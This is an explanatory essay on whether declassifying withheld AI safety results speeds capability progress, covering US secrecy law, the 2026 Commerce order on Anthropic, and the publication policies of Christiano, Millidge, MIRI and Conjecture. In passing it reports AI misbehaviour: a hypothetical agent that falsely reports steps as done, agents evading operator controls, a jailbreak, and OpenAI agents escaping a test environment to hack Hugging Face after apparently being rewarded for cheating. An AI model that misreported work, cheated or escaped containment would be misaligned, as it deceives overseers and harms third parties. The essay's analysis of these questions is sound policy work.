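# Whether declassifying selected AI safety results would speed up algorithmic progress

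## What it means to declassify an AI safety result

AI safety research studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm through error, deception or misuse. Companies and governments publish much of this research but withhold some, and part of what they withhold would also help readers build more capable systems. Suppose a company trains a model to do programming jobs that last many hours, but the model often reports steps as finished when they are not. The company's researchers find a training method that rewards the model for checking its work and admitting errors. The model's reports become honest, and it completes more of the long jobs because it catches mistakes before later steps depend on them. If the company publishes the method, other developers can use it to make their models both more honest and better at long jobs.

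A withheld result is a finding that its holder has chosen, or been ordered, not to publish. Declassification, in the broad sense that covers companies as well as states, means releasing such a result to more people than its holder had previously allowed to see it. They could be the general public, or only a few rival laboratories or a government institute. Selective release means publishing some withheld results, or parts of them, after reviewing each one.

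One kind of safety result is a test finding, which records what a model can do or will do. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a set of findings that Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, published in October 2026 with the US government's AI testing centre. Scale put 600 chemistry questions to roughly 30 models and found that a model that recognised a question as potentially dangerous still answered it in most cases. It held back test data so that developers could not train their models on the questions.

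Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained model and why it gives the outputs it does. A typical finding might be a pattern of internal activity that appears when a model outputs a false statement. Training methods change how a model behaves. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train one model to predict which outputs people prefer, then use its predictions to train another. Scalable oversight covers methods for judging AI work that people cannot easily check unaided, such as using another model to look for flaws in a long proof.

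Incident reports describe what went wrong in training, testing or use. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* summarises ten voluntary federal practices for responding when AI agents act without instruction and get around their operators' controls. One recommended step is to notify the government, which does not by itself inform the public.

A competitor can learn much more from some safety results than from others. A training method is nearly a set of instructions that a competitor could follow. An incident report mostly shows that something failed, though a detailed one may reveal how the company trains its agents.

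The competitor gains algorithmic progress, which is improvement in methods that lets a developer reach the same performance with less computing power. Suppose that with its old methods the company needs 100 days on a given cluster of chips to train a model that completes half of a set of long programming jobs, and that with the honesty method it needs 80. The compute-efficiency gain, meaning the factor by which a new method cuts the computing power needed for a given performance, is 100/80 = 1.25. The company can finish 20 days sooner, or it can train for the full 100 days and get a model that would have taken 125 days with the old methods, if the gain holds at the larger scale. Gains multiply when the methods do not overlap, so another method with a gain of 1.2 would bring the total to 1.5 and cut the original 100 days to about 67.

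If the company publishes, a rival can get the factor of 1.25 immediately. Otherwise, the rival would have to wait for the rediscovery time, which is how long other developers would need to obtain a withheld method on their own. Publication therefore has a much larger effect if the rediscovery time is three years than if it is two months, because the rival gets the method that much earlier.

### Misuse and acceleration

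Publishing a finding can lead to misuse, by helping someone do harm with an existing model, or to acceleration, by helping someone build a stronger model. People arguing about AI secrecy often conflate these two different harms.

In 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after US nuclear weapons, tested whether people could get weapons-related help from Claude, Anthropic's model. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic did not disclose the results because the work was sensitive, though it planned to share findings with scientific laboratories. Any list of prompts that worked would be useful to someone trying to build a bomb with Claude's help, but it would teach an AI developer almost nothing about training a better model. The honesty method, by contrast, would be very useful to a rival developer and of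 no use to a malicious user of an existing model.

The two harms also come from different readers. Misuse requires only one person with bad intentions, while acceleration requires an organisation that can pay for large training runs, and whose intentions may be excellent. A developer can often patch a deployed model against a leaked trick, but nobody can recall a training method once other laboratories have adopted it.

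Two terms can obscure the distinction between misuse and acceleration. An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread of true information, so the term covers both harms. "Dual-use" usually describes knowledge that can serve good or bad ends, as with Scale's chemistry questions. In this debate, it refers more narrowly to information that helps make AI systems both safer and more capable. Whether releasing such information would speed up algorithmic progress is a question about acceleration, and evidence about misuse matters mainly because holders so often give misuse as their reason for secrecy.

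### Who withholds results today

Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached, are the most likely to hold something like the honesty method. US trade-secret law protects business information that has economic value because others do not know it, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company therefore needs no permission to withhold a result and does not have to explain why. It may do so because it is worried about safety, because it wants to protect a commercial lead, or because nobody has found time to write the paper. Outsiders usually cannot tell which. Some companies have review policies for research papers, but they can change those policies at any time.

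The US government is known to withhold mostly information about tests. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. Section 3 requires federal agencies to run a classified benchmarking process for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes that designation. The section also calls for a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

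The White House finished the framework by its August deadline but declined to publish it. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified and that the framework is unclassified but not public. The White House could therefore publish the framework without declassifying anything in the legal sense. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The framework was still unpublished in September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* noted that neither the administration nor the companies have to release the results of a review, or even say that they took part.

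Critics and defenders of this secrecy have mostly argued about misuse and public trust. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, in Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, accepted that details that could help someone mount a cyberattack should stay secret, but wanted the restrictions to be narrow and the definitions and criteria to be public. A Semafor columnist was less concerned about the secrecy, arguing that the framework's real use is to give the government a head start on cyber offence and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway. Neither claimed that publication would help anyone train a stronger model, and it is hard to see how a definition of "covered frontier model" could. The benchmark questions are somewhat different, because a developer that had them could train a model to pass.

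The Commerce Department testing centre that worked with Scale also suddenly stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems, and Congress began asking why in August, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, a Spanish version of an Associated Press story.

### The export-control order of June 2026

State control reached its furthest point so far on June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside and outside the United States, from its two most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. The company understood that the government was acting on a report of a jailbreak,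 a way around a model's safeguards, and replied that other public models could find the same minor software flaws without one. This is only Anthropic's account, and the company says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

The legal instrument matters for research as well as products. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice telling one company that it now needs a licence to export something. Commerce relied partly on the US "deemed export" rule, under which releasing controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil can count as exporting it to that person's home country. According to the essay, the rule probably doesn't apply, because someone who types a prompt into Fable never sees the model's code or its weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. A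 June 23 lawsuit raised the same objection.

An unpublished training method would fit the theory better, because an engineer who explains one to a foreign colleague does transfer technical knowledge. A letter from Commerce covering such methods could restrict who may learn of a safety result, even inside the company that found it. The export regulations generally do not cover published technical information, so they restrict unreleased results most.

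Commerce did nothing of that kind in June, and it soon retreated. Tech Policy Press reported that the department first dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for named organisations and their foreign staff. *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (Digital Policy Alert, 2026) reports that the department ended the directive on June 30, and *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide. The episode lasted 18 days. It is evidence that officials will act fast, in secret and on contested legal ground when they fear misuse, but because it concerned access to models, it is much weaker evidence that they would stop a company from publishing a research finding.

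Pressure on the companies continued in other forms. Executive Order 14409 expressly creates no mandatory licensing. But the administration later told OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back models until US authorities had deemed them secure, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The British government then won early access for its AI Security Institute.

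### What US secrecy law can cover

Formal classification rests on Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009. The order was still in force in August 2026. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees the classification system, named it as the source of the rules in *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (2026).

ISOO's *Classified National Security Information* (2009) sets four conditions for classifying information. An official with classification authority must make the decision. The government must own, control or have produced the information, or someone must have produced it for the government. The information must belong to a listed category, such as scientific, technological or economic matters relating to national security. And the official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could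 reasonably be expected to cause.

Most AI safety work doesn't meet the condition of government ownership or control. If a company finds the honesty method with its own staff and money, the order gives officials no power to classify it, because the company didn't produce it for the government. Officials could classify the method if the company found it under a defence contract. The results of the government's own test of a company's model also meet the condition, because the government produced them.

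Other clauses also limit the power to classify. Officials may not classify basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security, and they may not classify anything to restrain competition. They therefore can't keep a result secret because they fear that one American company would catch up with another, though they might be able to if they fear that a hostile state's laboratories would catch up. Officials must declassify information once it no longer meets the standards for classification. In exceptional cases, they should also release information that still meets those standards, if the public interest in disclosure outweighs the damage.

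Declassification under these rules is slow. If an official can't set an earlier date, the default term is ten years, which is a very long time in AI. ISOO reported that the panel that hears final appeals had more than 1,200 appeals pending, over half of them because an agency had missed a deadline.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 is much broader within its own subject. Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?* explains that certain nuclear weapons information, which the act calls "restricted data", is secret from the moment anyone creates it. The government has used this power on private work. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported that officials had classified a privately developed process for enriching uranium with lasers, and that a senior official recalled at least one similar case. An AI test that drew real weapons-design details out of a model could well fall under the act,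 but a training method would not. Congress has passed no equivalent for AI research. Such a law would restrain publication in advance, which US courts presume to be unconstitutional.

By contrast, National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan issued in 1985, made it federal policy to leave federally funded fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible and to use classification where national security requires control. The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, and expressly distinguishes it from proprietary research. It protects a university group with a federal grant but does not apply to a company that keeps its own results private.

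The US government has formally classified the cyber benchmarks and thresholds under the June order, and probably the scores that models get on them. No public record appears to show that it has classified any other AI safety result, such as a training method, an interpretability finding or an oversight technique. Such results could still exist, since Executive Order 13526 lets an agency refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists when its existence is itself secret. But from what is known, a company would nearly always decide whether to declassify a result like the honesty method, with no legal test or deadline to meet.

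Supporters of publishing by default think a developer should release its safety results unless it can point to a specific and serious harm, because safety work improves when many people can use and check it. Supporters of withholding by default think a developer should keep back any safety result that could also raise capabilities, because faster progress leaves less time to make AI systems safe. Supporters of selective release think reviewers should examine withheld results one by one and publish them, in whole or in part, when the benefit to safety outweighs the speed-up in capabilities progress.

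## The case for publishing safety results by default

If a company publishes its honesty method, every rival gets a cheaper way to build strong models. Supporters of publishing by default think that this price is usually worth paying. Their argument has four premises:

1. A safety method protects people only from the models of developers who use it, so every frontier developer needs to have it.
2. Safety researchers are so few beside capability researchers that their papers add little to capability.
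3. Other people would soon find most of the ideas anyway.
4. Secrecy rules harm the safety research that they should protect.

If all four are true, publishing does little harm and withholding does a lot, so anyone who wants to withhold a result should have to justify it.

The first premise is hard to dispute, but it isn't enough to justify publication. Only a few companies train frontier models, and the company could share the honesty method with them in confidence. To justify sharing it with everyone else, supporters need the fourth premise, which implies that outside researchers would find flaws in the method and build on it.

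The fullest explanation of the second premise is in *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes*, by the machine-learning researcher Beren Millidge (2023). He wrote that "capabilities research is much more of an efficient market than alignment research", which is research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Capability researchers are more numerous, get quicker feedback from experiments and build freely on each other's work, so someone has probably already tried any simple idea that looks new to a safety researcher. If it failed, there may be no record, because negative results are hard to publish.

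This is a good reason to doubt that an outsider's untested idea will speed up progress, but a weaker reason to doubt the same of ideas from a safety team inside a frontier developer, which can test them on the company's best models. A small field can also produce a very influential method. RLHF came partly out of safety research and became a standard step in building commercial chatbots.

### Christiano on sharing what models can do

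Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) makes a much more detailed case for publishing results about what language models can do. Christiano, a safety researcher who helped develop RLHF, wrote the post at the request of ARC Evals (now METR), a group that tests whether AI systems could cause catastrophes. Much of the group's work concerned language-model agents, programs that call a language model repeatedly to work through a task in steps. Christiano wanted the group to share its test tasks, its results and its descriptions of what particular agents did well or badly.

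Christiano expected this to make people safer because underestimating a model leads to bad decisions. A developer that thinks its model is weak will spend too little on protecting it from theft. Even a careful developer might wrongly assume that its model can't tell a test from real use. Governments respond largely to evidence of dangerous capabilities. He thought that realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent.

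Christiano accepted that published test results on language models could attract investment and help researchers direct their work. But people who build the models already have a good sense of what the models can do, so the results mostly inform everyone else. The companies keenest to scale up were already short of computing power and trained staff, which limited how much extra enthusiasm could speed them up. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times as large as the harm from acceleration.

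Part of that guess depends on timing. In 2023 companies were spending billions of dollars on larger language models. If they spent only millions on agents, Christiano argued, many easy improvements would build up, and someone could later use them to make AI much more capable very quickly. Speeding up agents now would use some of those improvements early and slow progress later. He guessed that one day of acceleration would lead to half a day of delay later, and that a later day, when researchers could study powerful systems directly, was worth about two present ones.

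On those numbers, the trade breaks even. If *c* is the number of days given back for each day of acceleration, and *v* is the value of a later day measured in present days, the net gain is *cv* − 1, or 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0. Christiano was sympathetic to values of *c* from 0 to 0.9, so with *v* at 2 the result ranges from a loss of 1 day to a gain of 0.8 days. He thought *v* could well be higher, especially for policy, since governments do more about AI as it gets more powerful.

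The timing argument looks weaker in 2026 because it depends on the present being early enough that later days are worth more. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in his newsletter (*AI #195*) that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, and that Christiano had gone on a podcast to warn about the pace of progress. If powerful systems are that close, a day now is worth about as much as a day later. With *v* at 1, acceleration loses time for any *c* below 1. Short timelines don't weaken the argument about understanding in the same way, and may even strengthen it, since governments and developers have less time to correct a mistake about what models can do.

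Christiano's claim also had limits. He would share details of an agent's design that might slightly improve on the best existing agents, but only to the extent that they were hard to separate from the test results. He was reluctant to speed up the development of agents on purpose, even though he thought agents made of steps that people can follow were safer than one large opaque model, and he strongly discouraged others from trying it as a way to improve safety. He also didn't argue for publishing more efficient ways to train the underlying models. One reader concluded that sharing training techniques for those models is bad and sharing test results is good, but Christiano didn't put it that way.

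Scale's finding that models answer chemistry questions they recognise as dangerous is the kind of information Christiano wanted people to have. His estimate of five to ten doesn't cover the honesty method, which is a training method. However, he also argued that keeping quiet is not automatically the cautious choice, because limiting what the public understands about AI could itself end in catastrophe, and that argument applies to any result.

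### Millidge against treating ideas as information hazards

Millidge at first supported secrecy about dangerous ideas, but changed his mind after seeing how it worked in practice. He argued that people gain status by claiming to have an idea too dangerous to share, because the claim makes them look both brilliant and responsible, and nobody can check the idea and show that it's wrong. Several times he heard that someone had a hugely dangerous idea, then learned that it had been in the public literature for years, with mixed results.

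A common compromise is to share such ideas with a small group of trusted experts. Millidge thought that the group would soon have more ideas than it could judge, and that most of the insights needed to make AI safe would come from people outside it. He compared this to machine learning in 2012, when a program called AlexNet showed how well large neural networks could recognise images. He wrote that if only the experts of that year had been allowed to learn about later advances, most of the people who went on to improve the field would never have entered it.

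He would accept that an idea is an information hazard only if there is strong empirical evidence for the first three of these conditions and the fourth also holds:

1. The idea advances capabilities substantially, by more than the median paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.
2. It works on real machine-learning systems at scale.
3. The machine-learning community doesn't already know about it.
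4. There is no reason to expect it to affect safety and capabilities differently, which in practice means that it is a pure capability idea with no use for safety.

Millidge accepted some secrecy. He said that someone who found a completely new way to train models 100 times faster should generally keep it quiet.

Any dual-use result that is useful for safety fails the fourth condition, even if it meets the other three. The honesty method might well meet those three, since the company has tested it at scale and no rival has it, but it fails the fourth because it makes models more honest. A safety method that made training 100 times faster would fail it too, which is hard to reconcile with Millidge's own advice.

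An alignment researcher replying on the forum LessWrong rejected the fourth condition as a way to weigh benefits against drawbacks, and also disputed the second. In a world with modern aircraft but no rockets, early rockets would perform far worse than aircraft, or not work at all, until someone invented the right fuel. Inventing that fuel would still be a big step towards spaceflight. Similarly, a piece of theory about how the brain works might bring very powerful AI closer without improving any present system.

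The same researcher thought that the danger depends on who is speaking, and to whom. An unknown person who correctly guesses the next big idea in AI will probably persuade nobody, because people make such guesses all the time. A prominent scientist giving a keynote talk could persuade many people, and so could a team that releases working code. This weakens the case for applying Millidge's argument to frontier developers. He was drawing on his own experience and mostly describing people with untested ideas. A frontier developer usually knows whether its method works, and other developers would pay attention if it published.

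### The claim that someone else will do it anyway

Krueger, an AI safety researcher, examined the third premise in *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research*, a post written during the debate over whether OpenAI should release GPT-2. He thought the best argument for not worrying about one's effect on capabilities was that "someone else is probably going to do it if you don't", likely within six months. He mostly agreed with this argument. Whenever he had given up an ambitious capabilities project because of such worries, he soon saw somebody else do it.

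But as far as Krueger knew, nobody had tested the claim systematically. He suspected that researchers believed it partly because they wanted to continue their work, and partly because nobody around them seemed worried. He proposed that one to four people investigate it, for up to two years if it proved tractable, and write guidelines on when a safety researcher should change a project or withhold its results.

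Even if the six-month figure is right, the effects of many publications can add up. Suppose that ten groups each publish a method that improves compute efficiency by a factor of 1.05, and that others would have found each one six months later. Every group can truthfully say that it made little difference, but if the gains multiply, developers have a combined gain of 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.63, six months early. If all safety researchers always reason this way, this part of the field stays six months ahead of where it would otherwise be, and further ahead if later methods build on earlier ones.

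Christiano also thought that people tend to exaggerate how much depends on any one discovery. His main example was chain of thought, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Several people found it independently within two months of OpenAI releasing GPT-3 in 2020, and OpenAI staff had discussed it before they trained the model. But it didn't spread widely at first, because few people had access to GPT-3 and the technique didn't yet work very well. So a developer can come across an idea early without knowing that it's worth pursuing. A paper from a frontier developer showing that the idea works at scale could save rivals a lot of time.

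Rediscovery is also likely to be much faster for some results than others. In the LessWrong discussion of Millidge's essay, one participant contrasted the transistor, which several groups were trying to invent, with Claude Shannon's theory of information, which answered a question that hardly anyone had thought to ask. Another doubted that even Shannon's work had made practical technology arrive much sooner. The honesty method looks more like the transistor, because every developer that sells programming agents knows that the agents misreport their work and would like to fix this. An interpretability finding that nobody was looking for might take much longer to rediscover. Krueger made a similar exception for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that he thought had a reasonable case for keeping some research secret because it worked outside the mainstream.

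The researcher who answered Millidge drew a different conclusion from fast rediscovery. If capability researchers will soon find and publish an idea, a safety researcher can keep quiet, work on something else and use the idea once it's public. Waiting and publishing then both do little harm. A short rediscovery time therefore makes the decision less important, and doesn't by itself favour publication.

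AI systems that do research may be shortening the time it takes to rediscover a result. Willison (2026) quoted the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that even a rumour of someone working on a problem can now set off a massive AI-powered effort to solve it first. If this happens in AI research too, it supports the third premise. But it weakens the second, because a shortage of people will no longer stop developers from following up every safety paper for capability gains.

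### Supporters who want progress or fear monopoly

Some people support openness because they want AI to improve faster. *Public Intelligence*, a 2026 essay by a machine-learning researcher, calls for American investment in AI models whose weights, code and training data are all public. Its example is image-recognition models that only Google could train at first, but that people could build on a desktop computer less than a year later. The essay attributes such gains to open research, code and data, together with competition on shared tests. It also argues that the secrecy of AI laboratories in the 2020s harmed the wider engineering field.

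This weakens the case made by supporters of publication who worry about acceleration. Their position requires openness to add little to capability, but the essay recommends openness because it adds so much. Millidge's AlexNet example raises the same problem, since he used it to show how far secrecy would have slowed machine learning. Neither example is about safety papers in particular, which may contribute much less than the field as a whole. Still, anyone who thinks openness helps safety research this much should expect it to help capability research too.

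Other supporters worry more about concentrated power. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Ramez Naam (2026) argues that the greatest risk from AI is that a few people will control it. He wants many competing models, partly so that people defending computer systems have good tools and partly so that developers can use each other's AIs as checks. He was writing about access to AI more than about research papers, but a company that keeps its best safety methods secret also has knowledge that others need to compete with it or check its claims. For someone with this view, helping rivals catch up is a benefit of publication. Naam said he would reconsider if he believed that an AI model could by itself pose a material risk of extinction, as many supporters of secrecy do.

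Readers who don't already welcome faster progress have to be convinced that publishing a safety result adds little to capability and a lot to safety. Christiano's guess shows how much depends on the effect on capability. If publishing the honesty method did as much good as sharing test results but caused ten times as much acceleration, his ratio of between five and ten would fall to between a half and one, and the company would do better to keep the method private.

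## The case for withholding safety results by default

Some people would withhold the honesty method because they think AI is already improving faster than anyone can make it safe. Others would withhold it because it would help rivals catch up with a company or country they trust more. Both groups would keep the method from the public, but they disagree about who should have it. People worried about the overall pace might not want any frontier developer to use it, since it would make every developer's models stronger, while those worried about rivals want the leading developer to use it as much as possible.

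### Publishing when safety is behind

If AI could become very powerful before anyone knows how to align it, publishing a safety result helps only if it speeds up alignment more than it speeds up AI. Suppose a result would bring a solution to alignment four months closer and very powerful AI six months closer. Safety researchers would lose two months overall, so publishing the result would be harmful even though it is a real advance in safety.

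Supporters of withholding expect *b* to be larger than *a* for most dual-use results. They think building powerful AI takes fewer new ideas than aligning it, and that far more people are ready to use those ideas. Alignment may also require a long series of insights, each dependent on the one before, so an extra idea may not speed it up much. Whoever found the result can also use it for safety work without publishing it.

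In 2024, a writer on LessWrong took a nearly absolute version of this position, advising alignment researchers to share their ideas only in private with people they trust, or not at all. The writer argued that having only a small effect on capabilities doesn't justify sharing an idea, because the effect is still in the wrong direction. The writer also argued that an idea already being public doesn't justify discussing it, because discussion draws more attention to it.

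One participant in the discussion replied by quantifying an argument like Millidge's. If capability researchers outnumber safety researchers by more than ten to one and the two groups are equally able, moving every safety researcher to capability work would speed it up by less than 10%. If an end to publishing halved the pace of safety research, the loss would far exceed any benefit from secrecy. Both figures are assumptions, and an average is a poor guide to the effect of an unusually useful method such as RLHF. Fast rediscovery would also make *b* smaller and weaken the case for withholding.

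### MIRI's closed research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) adopted a policy of this kind. In its *2018 Update*, it announced that most of its results would stay internal unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

MIRI was looking for new foundations for AI that would be easier to understand and direct than neural networks. Its staff didn't think they could predict whether the resulting theory would help capability researchers, and they used two examples from mathematics to explain why. Interval arithmetic, which calculates with an upper and a lower bound in place of a single number, shows how large an error could be but doesn't make ordinary calculations any faster. MIRI would want everyone to have a theory like that. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a picture by itself, but it was central to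 the discovery of machine learning, so publishing a theory like it could speed up capabilities years later. MIRI concluded that it should be ready to delay publication for a very long time.

This reasoning fits the honesty method less well, because the company has already measured what the method does. MIRI also thought its worry mattered less if powerful AI was close, since a new theory would have little time to influence how people built such AI. The honesty method, however, works on existing models, so rivals could use it immediately.

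MIRI also chose secrecy because its researchers said they shied away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't checked, but thought more freely in closed rooms and retreats. The institute expected secrecy to make recruitment, funding, collaboration and getting outside feedback substantially harder, but still expected its research to go faster overall.

MIRI's research project progressed too slowly, and in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Nate Soares, then the executive director, wrote that it had "largely failed". He didn't know whether the staff had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard or the theory was wrong. MIRI still withheld most of its other research by default, but it published some, including a new mathematical framework for thinking about agents.

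MIRI (2024) says the institute began to retreat from alignment research in late 2020 and 2021. By the time of the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, it expected to put policy and communications ahead of research. It had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public and policymakers had been more receptive to its warnings than it expected. Its secrecy policy therefore covered a shrinking part of its work. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee called a 2020 and 2021 research push the right bet, but said it had produced "(essentially) nothing".

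This failure counts against MIRI's hope that closed research would be fast, but it doesn't prove that secrecy was the cause. The research was speculative, and MIRI was just as pessimistic about most of the alignment proposals that others had published.

### Conjecture's rules for secrets

Conjecture, a company working on alignment, wrote much more detailed rules in its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022). The rules cover only information that could speed up AI capabilities, such as code or techniques that train neural networks faster. This includes the fact that Conjecture is using, or even interested in, a published technique. This fits Christiano's point about chain of thought, since developers may ignore a public idea until they learn that somebody serious is using it.

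Conjecture's staff had to label each project as secret, private or public. They could discuss a secret project only with people on a written list, and a private one only with certain groups, which could include other alignment organisations. Anyone could ask to make a new project secret, and the company would normally agree. Conjecture could publish a private project only if all its members consented and a strong majority of trusted outsiders approved. It was considering Christiano and three other alignment researchers for that role.

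Conjecture justified these lists with a calculation. If each of *n* people independently has a probability *q* of keeping every secret, the probability that nobody leaks is *qⁿ*. For 30 people who are each 95% reliable, that is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. Even at 99% reliability, it is only about 74%. Conjecture concluded that secrets shared with the whole company would get out.

The version of Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) on the company's website omits the names of possible reviewers but keeps the requirement to consult outsiders. The company planned to review the policy every quarter and write better guidelines after some months of experience. It doesn't appear to have published an account of how the policy worked, and a detailed one would be hard to write without revealing some of the secrets the policy was meant to protect.

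### Soares on when to stop publishing

Soares (2023), in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, proposed a less strict policy for a field that was already publishing openly. He supported interpretability research and guessed that it wasn't yet close to improving capabilities much. He also thought the field needed to grow and that secrecy would make that harder. But he expected that if researchers ever understood models well enough to make a real difference to safety, they would come across serious capability improvements first, and he argued that they should start working in private before that happened.

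Soares thought it much more important to stop people publishing direct capabilities research. He proposed no policy, and presented his view as one side of a trade-off that researchers would have to weigh for themselves. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, also from 2023, described a growing number of researchers who no longer saw the field as entirely harmless. One reader of Soares's post suggested that the danger might increase as models get larger. Capability researchers have made much of their progress by trying small changes to models, and as this becomes more expensive, they may turn to interpretability for ideas.

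His advice is hard to follow, because researchers have to notice that they are close to a dangerous result before they publish the work that leads to it. If they wait for clear evidence that interpretability improves capabilities, someone may already have used their papers to produce that evidence.

### Protecting a lead

A company that finds the honesty method has paid for the research, and publishing it would benefit rivals who may be less careful. Suppose the company is nine months ahead of its nearest rival and wants to spend six of those months testing a new model. If publication cuts the lead to five months, the company can't finish testing before the rival catches up. The same reasoning applies to a country, except that its developers could share the method with each other without losing the national lead.

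A company's lead helps safety only if the company uses it to improve safety. Companies do sometimes slow down. Burg and Jekielek, writing for The Epoch Times, reported that OpenAI said on September 28, 2026 that it would pause the training and release of an advanced model that had failed to meet its safety standards, its second such pause in three months. But a company can also use its lead to build a stronger model, and then secrecy protects its profits without making anyone safer.

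People who make the national version of the argument usually have China in mind. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told the same outlet that much of China's progress comes from "being pulled along by ours". If he's right, publishing fewer American methods might slow Chinese developers down, but perhaps not by much, since they can also study American products, steal the methods or hire people who know them.

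Kokotajlo was arguing for a slowdown. He wants the largest American companies to be forced to move resources away from autonomous AI development, which he expects would delay China as well. He also fears that whoever controls superintelligent AI will have far too much power, and he doesn't trust companies to disclose serious safety concerns voluntarily. Someone who shares those fears could accept his claim about China and still not want the leading company to decide what stays secret.

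### Why waiting can be safer, and when it isn't

Supporters of withholding, whether they fear rivals or the overall pace of AI progress, rely on the fact that a company can publish the honesty method later but can't take it back after publishing. Conjecture called this rule "No take-back-sies". The rule makes waiting attractive to a company that is unsure what publication would do and expects to find out.

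Suppose publishing the method would do net harm *H* with probability *p*, and would otherwise bring a benefit *B*. The expected value of publishing now is (1 − *p*)*B* − *pH*. If the company waits until it knows whether the method is beneficial, and publishes only if it is, the expected value is (1 − *p*)(*B* − *D*), where *D* is the benefit lost to delay. Waiting is therefore better when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*D*.

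With a 20% chance of harm, *H* at 10 and *B* at 5, publishing now is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2. If the delay reduces *B* by 1, waiting is worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 and the company should wait. If it reduces *B* by 3, waiting is worth only 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and the company should publish now. The two options are equal when the reduction is 2.5. This is the best case for waiting, because it assumes that the company will learn whether publishing would cause harm. A company that withholds the method without studying it loses some of the benefit without learning this.

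In 2018, *D* was probably small for MIRI, since hardly anyone could have used its unfinished theory. It is much larger for the honesty method, because developers are training programming agents all the time. If a developer releases the weights of a dishonest model, it can't recall the copies. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can retrain it later, but can't undo what the model has already done.

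In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Burg and Jekielek, at least 700 agents took part, and Kokotajlo thought their training had rewarded them for cheating. If another company had been withholding a training method that would have prevented this, publishing it in August would have been too late. So the effects of delay can also be irreversible, and a company shouldn't assume that withholding a result keeps its options open without risk.

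MIRI recognised some of these costs in 2018. The later it released a finding, the less time other people would have to build on it, and the more likely they were to waste effort rediscovering it. Once they have rediscovered it, keeping it secret no longer has any benefit.

### Finding mistakes in secret work

If a group publishes nothing, outsiders can't find its mistakes. Soares didn't know which of his three explanations for MIRI's failure was right, and outside researchers who hadn't seen the work couldn't help him decide. They also couldn't learn which approaches to avoid. One reader of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* complained that it was hard to judge whether MIRI deserved money when it had withheld most of its work. A MIRI employee replied that the lack of a full list of its outputs wasn't due to fear of speeding up AI, which shows how easily outsiders can misjudge why an organisation hasn't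 published something.

Supporters of withholding reply that researchers can check each other's work in private. Soares wanted a cross-organisation network whose members would share freely with each other and promise not to use what they learned to advance capabilities. Conjecture allowed outsiders into its secret projects, and MIRI kept open the option of sharing with other closed groups. A trusted colleague can find an error in a proof or a badly designed experiment.

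A private network is much less useful for improving tools. One reader of Soares's post compared interpretability to the software libraries for building neural networks, which became good because thousands of users complained about and changed them. That reader would accept capabilities arriving six months early if, five years later, everyone could easily look inside their models.

Conjecture's calculation suggests that a large network would probably leak too. If 100 people each have a 99% chance of keeping its secrets, the chance that nobody leaks is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A smaller network would keep secrets better but find fewer mistakes, especially if its members chose each other because they already agreed about the risks. It could invite people who doubt that the results are dangerous, but those people would have less reason to keep the results secret.

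## The case for releasing a selection

A company with ten unpublished safety results doesn't have to treat them all alike. It could publish a test that catches models claiming to have finished steps they haven't, which would mostly help developers notice the problem. It could withhold a method for making models more honest, which would also help rivals build stronger models. Supporters of selective release argue that results differ so much in how much they add to safety and to capability that choosing case by case is better than applying any single rule to all of them, provided the people choosing don't make too many mistakes.

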